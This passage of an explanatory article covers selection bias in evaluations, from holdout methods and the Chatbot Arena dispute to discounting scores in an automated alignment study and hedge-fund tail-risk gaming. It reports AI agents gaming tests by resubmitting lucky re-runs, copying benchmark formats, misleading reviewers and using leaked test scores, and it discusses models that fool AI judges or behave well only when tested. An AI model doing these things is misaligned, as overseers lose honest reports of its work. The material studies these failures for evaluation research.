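| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the inflation from picking the best submission grows like √(ln *k*/*n*), while the inflation from the vote grows like √(*k*/*n*). Novy-Marx's combinations of lucky stock signals were inflated in much the same way. Few developers would run such a vote on purpose, but merging the features of every prompt that scored above average is similar.

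### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues limit the leak by revealing as little as possible. The developer has an open set of practice scenarios, and an evaluator keeps a hidden set, or *holdout*, from the same population. For each candidate, their algorithm, Thresholdout, takes these steps:

1. Calculate the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, report the practice average.
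3. Otherwise, report the hidden average with noise added, and deduct one from a budget *B*.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

In step 2 the developer learns only that the practice score is trustworthy. The noise gives the answers a property called *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one hidden scenario would barely change the probability of any set of answers. So a developer who uses these answers to design candidates can't fit the candidates closely to particular hidden scenarios.

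Suppose the developer asks about *m* candidates. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget runs out, provided that the holdout contains at least some constant times

(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min(*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ)))

scenarios. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so one holdout can check an enormous number of them if few overfit the practice set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out the limit on those few: their number can grow only with the square of the holdout's size.

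### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, answers a narrower question, namely how good the best candidate so far is. It keeps a published best score and treats each new candidate as follows:

1. Score the candidate on the hidden scenarios.
2. If it beats the published score by more than a fixed step η, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

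Scores lie between 0 and 1, so only about 1/η candidates can raise the published score. From every other answer, the searcher learns only that the candidate fell short. The number of possible histories is therefore small enough to add up the chance of error over all of them, as Bonferroni's rule does for a list. After *k* candidates, the published score is very likely to be within a constant times (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the best true score so far.

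Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can accurately answer many more than *n*² adaptively chosen questions about *n* data points. The Ladder avoids this limit by answering a narrower question, which doesn't require scoring every candidate.

Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that publishes a new score only if it improves on the old one by about one standard error of the difference. When they attacked it with random answers, its error was no larger than the error from picking the best of the same number of random submissions. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm in such cases, but not how much it would help if participants had overfit the leaderboard.

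The guarantee assumes one participant with one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of data points needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts. AI agents that pool their feedback would therefore need to share a single Ladder. Chen and colleagues' automated alignment researchers pooled theirs through a shared leaderboard.

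### What the guarantees cost

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter Ladder that reports one bit per trial, indicating whether the candidate beat the best so far. The search also ends after a fixed number of improvements. The first trial always counts as an improvement, so with *T* trials, at most C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1) histories can lead to the *j*-th improvement, one for each way to place the other *j* − 1 improvements among the later trials. For 150 trials and seven improvements, that is about 14 billion histories. The error depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is only about 23.

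The table shows how many independent scenarios each method requires for 150 trials. With that many, an evaluator can be 95 percent sure that the scores the method covers are within 5 points of their true values.

| Method | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of 150 candidates | 1,740 |
| One-bit Ladder, at most seven improvements | 5,800 |
| Original Ladder, with a well-chosen step | 300,000 |
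| Reusable holdout with a budget of ten | 58 million |

The reusable holdout's guarantee covers every answer it gives, while the Ladders' guarantees cover only the best candidates. The proofs allow for the worst possible search and use loose constants, so typical errors should be much smaller than the guaranteed limits. Still, none of these guarantees is much use to an evaluator with only 400 scenarios. Even the one-bit Ladder would guarantee only that scores are accurate to within 19 points, whereas testing the winner on 400 new scenarios would guarantee about 7 points by the same kind of calculation.

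### Discarding failures or training against the test

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that an alignment test is far more useful for rejecting models than for training them. Suppose 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a misaligned model that fails would need only a small change to pass. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer discards each failure and tries another random idea until a model passes, that model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. This takes five or six attempts on average.

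If the developer instead trains the model to pass, training may make only that small change. Nearly every misaligned model would then pass, and the chance that the model is aligned would stay at about 10 percent. The 50 percent figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, while the 10 percent figure is MacDermott's judgement about how training would go.

The calculation treats the ideas as independent, and readers objected that they probably aren't. Alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that none do. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that 80 percent of the ideas work and a seven-in-eight chance that none do, which still averages 10 percent. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50 percent, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is 23 percent. If the first two fail and the third passes,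 the chance for the third is 8 percent, because each failure is evidence that no idea works. A developer who keeps going until something passes will get an aligned model about 12 percent of the time.

MacDermott's developer also accepts any model that passes, while most searches keep the highest scorer, which can help or hurt. Suppose aligned models' scores follow a normal curve, and misaligned models' scores follow another with a lower average. If the curves are equally wide, very high scores come almost entirely from aligned models, and the top scorer of 1,000 models will be aligned more than 99 percent of the time. If the misaligned curve is three times as wide, because a few misaligned models are extremely good at looking aligned, the top scorer will be aligned only about 2 percent of the time. In both cases the test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones,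 so a developer can't tell from those two rates whether it is safe to pick the top scorer.

Developers also learn from failures. One who studies why a model failed and adjusts the next training run is partly training against the test by hand. If that raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10 to 50 percent, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50 to 17 percent. But the adjustments may also make more models aligned. A critic of MacDermott's argument pointed out that both effects matter, since

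odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

If training on the test made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models to 60 percent, the developer would do better than by discarding the models that failed. Training against a test therefore isn't necessarily worse, but a developer who does it needs other evidence that the models have improved, because the test can no longer provide it.

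MacDermott accepts that discarding failures achieves little when good ideas are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Passing seven independent tests of that strength would raise the chance to 56 percent. Real tests may be far from independent, because a model that can detect testing might pass all seven for that reason.

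### How much overfitting researchers have measured

MacDermott also argues from experience that choosing models by validation score, which machine-learning researchers do all the time, causes far less overfitting than training on the validation data would. Two 2019 studies support him. In the first, as Bertran and colleagues recount, researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that the field had reused for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over, which suggests that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. The second compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

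One explanation is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the effective number of trials. Another, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder algorithm.

Bertran and colleagues looked for overfitting by AI research agents. Their agent, a Claude Opus model, developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds per task, and saw a validation score after each round. The models' scores on data the agent never saw stayed close to their validation scores on all eight tasks. One-bit feedback worked about as well as full scores, or slightly better.

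The researchers then tested whether the agent's discoveries were simple enough to summarise. A second agent described each improved model in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third tried to rebuild the model from that description and the training data. For 38 of 41 improvements, the rebuilt model matched the original to within 5 percent or beat it. A description that short can hold little detail about particular test items, which may be why the search overfitted so little.

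The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10 percent better on the validation data than on unseen data. Rebuilding from a 128-token description did not reproduce the validation result in any of these 38 cases, but failed in only six of the other 64, so the method could also be used to check for this kind of cheating. It would not detect a judge that scores evasive answers as honest, because an instruction to answer evasively also fits in a few tokens.

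*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) studied agents that search for solutions to 30 Kaggle competitions. Earlier agents had got worse when they searched for longer, and picking their final entries by test score instead of validation score would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noisy scoring rather than overfitting, which researchers had blamed. The agents scored their own solutions on data splits that kept changing, so a lucky split or a bug could make a solution wrongly appear to be the best so far.

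Their system fixes the splits, hides the answers, scores every candidate externally and keeps a separate set of data for the final choice. With these changes, its average position rose from the 72nd percentile of human competitors after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without them, it stayed at about the 57th. Choosing the final entry on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing on the separate set, which suggests that the agents had not memorised the search data. But the earlier agents' scores were still inflated by selection, because choosing candidates that had lucky splits is also a form of the winner's curse. Even the new system finished about four percentile points below where it would have finished by choosing on the test data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could still appear as agents get more computing power.

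Hiding the test results matters because agents will use them if they can. Luo and colleagues had two research systems choose among five finished experiments, after reversing the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49 percent of the time, up from 0 percent with the original scores. Agent Laboratory chose it 10 percent of the time, up from 1 percent.

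### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Users keep supplying Chatbot Arena with new questions, which is meant to help its score resist overfitting. The dispute over the private variants that Meta and others tested there in 2025 was partly about how much this helps. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated a developer who tests several variants and publishes only the best. Its text reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but one of its summaries reports about 100 points for ten.

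LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation drew scores from a normal curve, so the result depended entirely on the width chosen for that curve. LMArena also objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and it considers helping developers find the best variant to be one purpose of a benchmark. LMArena used real Arena data to simulate testing 50 identical variants and found negligible differences. It called the effect an order of magnitude smaller than the disputed 100 points.

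A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 20 identical variants would score about 12 points too high. That is far less than 100 points, but it can still change the rankings. When the critics entered the same model twice, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

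LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. New votes are a fresh test only if the site counts them separately. The site had been publishing a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including those cast before its release. If a variant wins on 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 more, averaging all 6,000 removes only half of the bias.

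Private testing also gives developers users' prompts, which they can train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts. The added Arena data brought limited benefits on other tasks. New votes would not reveal this kind of overfitting, because they come from the same population of users and prompts as the training data.

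## Discounting the score of a model found by automated alignment research

In the alignment study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents saw every score before proposing their next training method. The study gives enough detail to estimate how much luck raised its best results, although the estimate requires assuming some of the noise figures.

It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research, then described each method and wrote its code. An automated monitor rejected code that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A separate evaluator scored the trained models,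 and the agents never saw the test questions. Each search lasted up to 48 hours.

### The scoring rule

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training closed:

closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score).

A model that improves from 50 to 91 percent closes 82 percent of the gap to 100 percent. The leaderboard score is the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the first version of the study, reports that the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure.

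| Failure | Methods tried | Best leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

The geometric mean keeps a method from winning on one benchmark alone, but it makes the score very sensitive to luck on any benchmark where the method made little progress. The best sycophancy method closed 68 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 percent on a second, so its overall score of 26 percent implies only about 8 percent on the third. If the third benchmark has 200 questions and the original model got half of them right, four more lucky answers would raise the overall score to 30 percent. For a method that closes 82 percent of the gap on each of three such benchmarks, four more lucky answers on one of them would add only about 1.3 points.

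### Three layers of data

The agents optimized for the first layer, the benchmarks that make up the leaderboard score. For deception, these benchmarks are three parts of MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes.

The second layer is a hidden benchmark for each failure, which file permissions kept the agents from reading. Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the top three methods on the leaderboard did best on the hidden benchmark. The third layer consists of audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents scenarios, tries to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation, and rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody used the audit scores to choose a method, so the audits are a fresh test for the main searches.

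Choosing among three methods by their scores on the hidden benchmark also adds a small winner's curse. The benchmarks have about 200 questions on average, so a score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, and the best of three equally good methods would score up to 3 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their main results by using the method that came first on the leaderboard, regardless of its hidden score. That method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. They also applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. But they measured those gains on the same hidden benchmarks, so some of the luck tied to particular questions may have carried over.

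The audits also show how much the final gains in score were worth. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods at different leaderboard ranks 100 times each.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

(In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the data an agent reads.) For deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the winner could still have a modest real advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop providing useful information past a certain point, or that such small models cannot get much safer. The winner's curse probably contributes too.

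### Which reported numbers are inflated

The winner's curse affects all the best leaderboard scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it also affects the comparison with human researchers. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150, while each human idea got one try, averaged over three training runs.

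Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, adds that the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap on average across several searches. This shows that the search that reached 82 percent was not unusually lucky, but it does not remove the winner's curse, because the average is taken over the inflated best score from each search. The summary compares this 85 percent, an average of the agents' best methods, with 20 percent for the average human idea. The best human idea for deception closed 68 percent.

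The reported speed is also biased. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, but a lucky score can put a method ahead before any method is really better than that idea.

In a separate experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Because the agents were optimizing the audit scores directly, the audits no longer served as an independent test, and the true difference from the released model is probably larger than 7 percentage points.

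Selection can also hide side effects. The evaluator rejected a method if its 95 percent interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule misses drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winners got worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to pass, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten. The first version of the study said that the methods preserved general capability, and the final version says that they "largely" did.

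Two larger, week-long searches limited how often a model could refuse harmless requests. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method closed 48 percent of the gap but refused too much. The best method that passed closed 22 percent, and the lower end of its interval for refusals was exactly at the limit. A search that keeps the highest-scoring method that passes tends to find models that refuse slightly too much but passed the check by luck. Lowering the winner's safety score would not correct this.

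### Why a re-run is a trial

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. Of these, 26 were re-runs of an unchanged model, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer (some methods fell into more than one category). One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported winner.

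A re-run counts as a trial because the random part of the score changes while the model's true value doesn't, and the leaderboard keeps the highest result. If the same model is scored five times with independent errors, the best score is on average 1.16 standard errors too high. Averaging the five scores would give an unbiased estimate and cut the standard error by more than half. Re-running a model to check for noise inflates the result as much as re-running it to get a higher score, if the developer keeps only the best score.

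Agents can spend much of a search resubmitting nearly the same work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes Claude agents that gathered evidence for a blog post scored by a noisy AI judge. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because all the agents had started resubmitting the same text until it got a high score. On another task, one agent made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. A commenter reported that the last 13 of an agent's 20 submissions were versions of one algorithm with different random seeds, although the agent had been told that only a separate hidden test mattered.

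Limiting submissions may not help much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, an overlapping team, also caught agents picking lucky seeds in an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They found that a cap suppressed such tricks only when it was as low as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours. The count of 26 also probably understates the number of repeated trials, since a monitor looking for cheating can miss near-copies that an agent submitted in good faith. A trial ledger should include all repeated trials, including these near-copies.

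### A discount for the deception score

Suppose a developer wants to know how far to discount the 82 percent score, and whether the search really found something better than the best human idea, which scored 68 percent. No study has tested the following procedure on alignment scores, and several of its inputs are assumptions.

1. **Count the trials.** There were 163, including methods that failed the capability check, so 150 is close enough. If the developer had run several searches and reported the best, the trials in all of them would count. Chen and colleagues ran about a dozen searches on deception for another experiment, most likely well over 1,000 trials in total.

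2. **Measure the noise.** The developer should score the same model several times and also retrain it with new seeds. Chen and colleagues do not report the spread of leaderboard scores from such repeats, so assume a standard error of 2 points. Repeats on the same questions cannot reveal luck in the choice of questions, which has to be calculated. Assume three benchmarks with 200 questions each, on which the original model scores 50 percent. A method that truly closes 68 percent of each gap would score 84 percent, with a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or 2.6 points. That is 5.2 points of the gap on each benchmark and 3.0 points for the three together. The total noise is √(3.0² + 2²), or 3.6 points.

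3. **Estimate the effective number of trials.** The agents tried similar methods on the same model and questions, so their errors overlap. In the sycophancy search, 98 percent of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In repeated searches on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the later methods were about as varied as if the agents had used 1.3 families of methods equally often, out of eight. Similar methods need not have similar errors, though, and measuring the correlation would take each method's results question by question. Assume a correlation of 0.5. The 150 trials are then equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

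4. **Calculate the discount.** The expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws is 1.87. Multiplying by 3.6 gives a discount of 6.7 points, which lowers the winner's score to about 75 percent.

5. **Calculate the threshold.** To show that at least one method beats 68 percent, the developer can use Bonferroni's rule with the full count of 150, which is valid whatever the correlation. The winner must be 3.40 standard errors above 68, or about 80 percent.

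6. **Retest the winner.** The developer should retrain it with new seeds and score it on new questions from the same sources.

The table repeats steps 3 to 5 for other numbers of trials, with the same noise and correlation.

| Trials | Effective trials | Discount | Discounted score | Score needed to beat 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3.9 points | 78% | 77% |
| 150 | 20 | 6.7 points | 75% | 80% |
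| 1,000 | 56 | 8.3 points | 74% | 82% |

The agents' score of 82 percent is clearly better than the best human idea's 68 percent if it came from ten trials. With 150 trials the margin is narrow, and with 1,000 the result is borderline. These comparisons treat the human score as exact, although it is also noisy and was the highest of six ideas' scores.

The amount of noise matters more than the exact number of trials. Going from 150 trials to 1,000 raises the threshold by less than 2 points. If the noise were 5 points instead of 3.6, the threshold for 150 trials would be 85 percent, and the winner would fall below it. A few repeat runs to measure the noise would therefore be more useful than deciding exactly which trials to count.

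The discount of 6.7 points is probably too large, because it treats all the methods as equally good. Many early methods closed much less of the gap and had no realistic chance of winning. But the agents adapted their methods to earlier scores, so the threshold may be too low. A retest avoids both problems. With 800 new questions per benchmark and four new training runs, the standard error would fall to about 1.8 points, and the new score would have no winner's curse.

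None of the published results comes from exactly this kind of retest, because the hidden benchmarks and audits contain different tasks. On deception, the winner closed 82 percent of the gap between the original model's score and the best possible score on the benchmarks, but only about 28 percent in the audits. A discount of 7 or 8 points cannot explain that difference, so the audit tasks must be harder or test something different. On prompt injection, the winner did about as well in the audits (86 percent) as on the benchmarks (79 percent).

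Even a method that passes a retest may fail at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, and it improved the results by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it badly.

### Errors that all three layers share

A method can score well on a benchmark by exploiting something particular to it, and discounting the score for luck will not remove that gain. Chen and colleagues had agents search for methods that improved the score on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap there, but it closed only 2 percent of the gap on one other benchmark and widened it by 12 percent on another. It closed 69 percent on the hidden benchmark, so a developer who checked only that one would have thought the method worked broadly.

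In a repeat of the experiment, three separate teams of eight agents each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed between 24 and 79 percent of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for. On average, the teams' winning methods barely improved results on benchmarks they were not optimized for. The main results are much more trustworthy than these because the main experiment required progress on several benchmarks at once.

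The layers in the main study were also similar by design. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks and audit scenarios that test the same kind of failure as the climbing benchmarks, but in new settings. For deception, that failure is lying under pressure. They treat lying at a user's request as a separate failure, so a model could pass all three layers and still lie when told to.

AI judges are another possible source of shared error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and rated the audits, and language models graded some of the benchmarks. A confidently evasive model that fooled those judges could pass every layer, and so could a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The larger searches rejected models that showed more signs of recognising an audit, but this check would miss a model that recognised an audit without showing it.

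*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such problems could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it. The paper also points out that uncertainties in different pieces of research are correlated, because the agents share weights and training data, and the studies share assumptions and methods. Three good results may then be much weaker evidence than three independent ones. The correlation in step 3 cannot correct for this, because it covers only the errors of methods scored on the same benchmarks.

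Some failures have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that a failure may be too new for anyone to have built a test for it, or too minor in today's models to seem worth testing. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, but in this study the methods trained for about 30 minutes and the audits lasted at most five turns. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. The deception score doesn't measure any of these things, whether it is 82 or 75 percent.

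## Strategies that look safe because their losses are rare

A retest on new questions can miss a rare harm as easily as the first test did. Investors face the same problem with strategies that earn steady profits by accepting a small chance of a very large loss. Until the loss happens, the record contains only profits, so this risk is called a *hidden tail risk*.

### A fund with a superb record

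In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how good such a record can look. Hedge funds are private investment funds that face few restrictions on what they trade and usually keep their strategies secret. Lo calculated the fund's returns from actual market prices between January 1992 and December 1999.

| | Lo's fund | S&P 500 index |
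|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 invested | $27.21 | $3.67 |

The fund made this money by selling *put options*, a kind of insurance against a fall in prices. The buyer of a put pays the seller an upfront fee, the *premium*. If the index is below an agreed level (the *strike*) when the option expires, the seller pays the buyer the difference. Otherwise the seller pays nothing and keeps the premium. Lo's fund sold puts with strikes about 7 percent below the current index, so it lost money only when the market fell sharply.

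The fund started with $10 million. In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 put contracts that had a strike of 360 and expired in March. Each contract covered 100 units of the index at $4.625 a unit, so the sale brought in about $1.1 million. The index stood at 411 in March, so the fund owed nothing. If the index had fallen 20 percent, to 310, the fund would have owed $50 a unit, or $11.5 million in total, which is more than all the money it had.

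The fund's worst period was August and September 1998, when it lost 32 percent while the index fell 14 percent. It recovered the loss within two months and finished the year up 87 percent. The strategy takes no skill, and Lo says few investors would pay hedge-fund fees for it if they knew what it was.

Correcting for the size of a search would not have exposed the fund. Suppose an investor had found it by picking the best of 1,000 independent strategies, and assumed the others differed only by sampling error. The fund would still have passed, with a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of about 0.97 calculated from Lo's monthly returns. The formula's adjustment for skewness would not have helped, because the fund's recorded returns were skewed slightly toward gains.

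### Why the Sharpe ratio favours these strategies

Selling insurance raises the Sharpe ratio even when the data contain the right number of crashes. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the strategy with the highest true Sharpe ratio for a manager who has no information beyond what the market has. That strategy gives up the largest gains and takes on larger losses in a crash. An unusually good year increases the standard deviation, so selling the largest gains lowers the measured risk, and the money from the sale raises the average return.

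In one example, a stock index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. For each share of the index, the manager sells 2.6 puts with a strike 12 percent below the current price and 0.77 *calls* with a strike 12 percent above it. A call pays its buyer if the price rises above the strike. Selling these options raises the Sharpe ratio to 0.74, close to the highest possible value of 0.75.

The effect is much larger in a short record without a crash. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes a manager who sells one option and puts all the money in a risk-free asset. If the option expires worthless, the manager has a positive return with no variation, so the Sharpe ratio is infinite. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26 for an analyst who knew in advance which companies in each industry would do best. That analyst's ratio was lower because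 the gains varied from year to year.

They also describe a real case, based on a *Wall Street Journal* report. In 1998 a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. It appears to have achieved that ratio partly by selling puts, and it told investors that they could lose money only if the underlying stocks fell more than 30 percent. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

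### Faking skill with a fair bet

A manager with no skill can imitate almost any record of steady success. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove this with a simple scheme. Suppose a manager has $100 million and wants to beat Treasury bills by 10 percent a year:

1. The manager sells 110 bets on an event with a 1-in-11 chance of happening that year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each bet pays its buyer $1 million if the event happens. Its fair price is $1 million/11, so the manager collects $10 million.
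2. The manager puts the whole $110 million in Treasury bills, so the fund can always pay.
3. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps the $110 million plus interest, and has beaten Treasury bills by 10 percent.
4. If it does happen, the buyers get the $110 million and the investors are left with only the interest.

The bets are fair, so on average the fund does no better than Treasury bills. But it survives each year with probability 1/1.1, so it has a (1/1.1)⁵ ≈ 62 percent chance of a perfect five-year record. In general, a manager who fakes an annual excess return of *a* for *T* years goes undetected with probability 1/(1 + *a*)ᵀ.

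| Faked excess return per year | Chance of a perfect 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reporting doesn't change these figures, because a manager who must report daily can sell a much smaller bet each day and still have the same chance of surviving the whole period.

The scheme can earn the manager large fees. Hedge funds commonly charge 2 percent of the assets each year plus 20 percent of any return above a benchmark. For a close variant of the scheme with a 10 percent chance of ruin each year, Foster and Young calculate expected fees of more than $19 million over five years.

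### Why better contracts don't solve the problem

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, prove that no contract based only on returns can attract skilled managers while deterring unskilled ones. An imitator who avoids the rare loss has the same record as a skilled manager and earns the same fees. In the example above, the imitator's expected fees are therefore at least 62 percent of what the contract pays a skilled manager for five years of 10 percent gains.

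Deferring the bonus until the end of the contract stops an imitator from collecting payments before a crash, but an imitator who never crashes still gets paid. Suppose a contract pays 20 percent of the excess gain after ten years, and the benchmark doubles in that time. A manager who fakes an extra 3 percent a year on a $100 million fund has a 74 percent chance of receiving $13.8 million and a 26 percent chance of receiving nothing. A *clawback*, which makes managers return past bonuses after a later loss, has the same weakness, because an imitator who has to return every bonus is still no worse off than before starting the fund.

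Investors could also require the manager to keep some personal money in the fund. The imitator would lose it in a crash, but because the bets are fair, it would earn the same as Treasury bills on average. The manager may be able to cancel the risk by trading elsewhere. A 2008 revision of *The Hedge Fund Game* adds that *high-water marks* don't help enough either. Under these, the manager earns a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, but an imitator's fund keeps reaching new peaks until it collapses.

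Penalties can leave an imitator with a loss, but any penalty large enough to keep out imitators who care only about average profit also keeps out skilled managers. A penalty is enforceable only if the manager deposits the money in advance. Suppose the deposit is $10 million, and the manager forfeits it if the fund collapses within five years. With all amounts measured relative to Treasury bills, a skilled manager could have invested the $10 million privately at an extra 10 percent a year and gained $6.1 million, so they won't accept the contract unless the fee is larger than that. An imitator has a 62 percent chance of earning the fee and a 38 percent chance of losing the deposit, so the contract is profitable on average if the fee is above 0.38 × $10 million/0.62. This is also $6.1 million, so any fee that attracts the skilled manager attracts the imitator too.

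These contracts fix the payment dates in advance instead of adapting them to performance. Even with that restriction, the results are a serious problem for investors, who may be unable to tell good funds from bad ones. "I can fake any series of returns by gambling," Foster told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

### What investors learn from seeing the positions

Foster and Young (2010) conclude that deferred bonuses and clawbacks need to be combined with disclosure of a manager's positions and strategy. An investor who could see that the fund had sold 110 bets would know about the possible $110 million loss before it happened. The fund's returns don't show this risk in any year the fund survives.

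An investor who sees all of a fund's positions can still miss the danger. Lo invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, that trades 500 securities, never sells an option, and lets investors see every trade. In one stock, the fund buys more shares as the price falls and sells them as it rises, in amounts set by a formula that reproduces the gains and losses from selling a put on ten million shares. These trades look like ordinary bargain hunting. To recognise the danger, an investor would have to work out how the fund's holdings respond to prices, for 500 securities at once.

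Skilled managers also have a reason to refuse disclosure, since competitors could copy their trades. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence that a manager is hiding a risk.

### Measures that managers cannot manipulate

If investors can't see the positions, they can at least use a better measure than the Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that managers cannot raise, on average, without real information or skill. As Rácz explains, such a score must satisfy four conditions:

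- It rises whenever a return rises.
- It penalises a loss more than it rewards a gain of the same size, so borrowing to take bigger risks doesn't automatically raise it.
- It treats each period separately, so a manager can't improve it by changing the fund's risk after a lucky or unlucky start.
- It has a particular mathematical form, a power function, which makes it consistent with how markets price risk.

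To calculate the score, divide the fund's growth in each period by the growth of a risk-free asset and call the result *g*. A fund that gains 6 percent more than the risk-free asset has *g* = 1.06. The score is then

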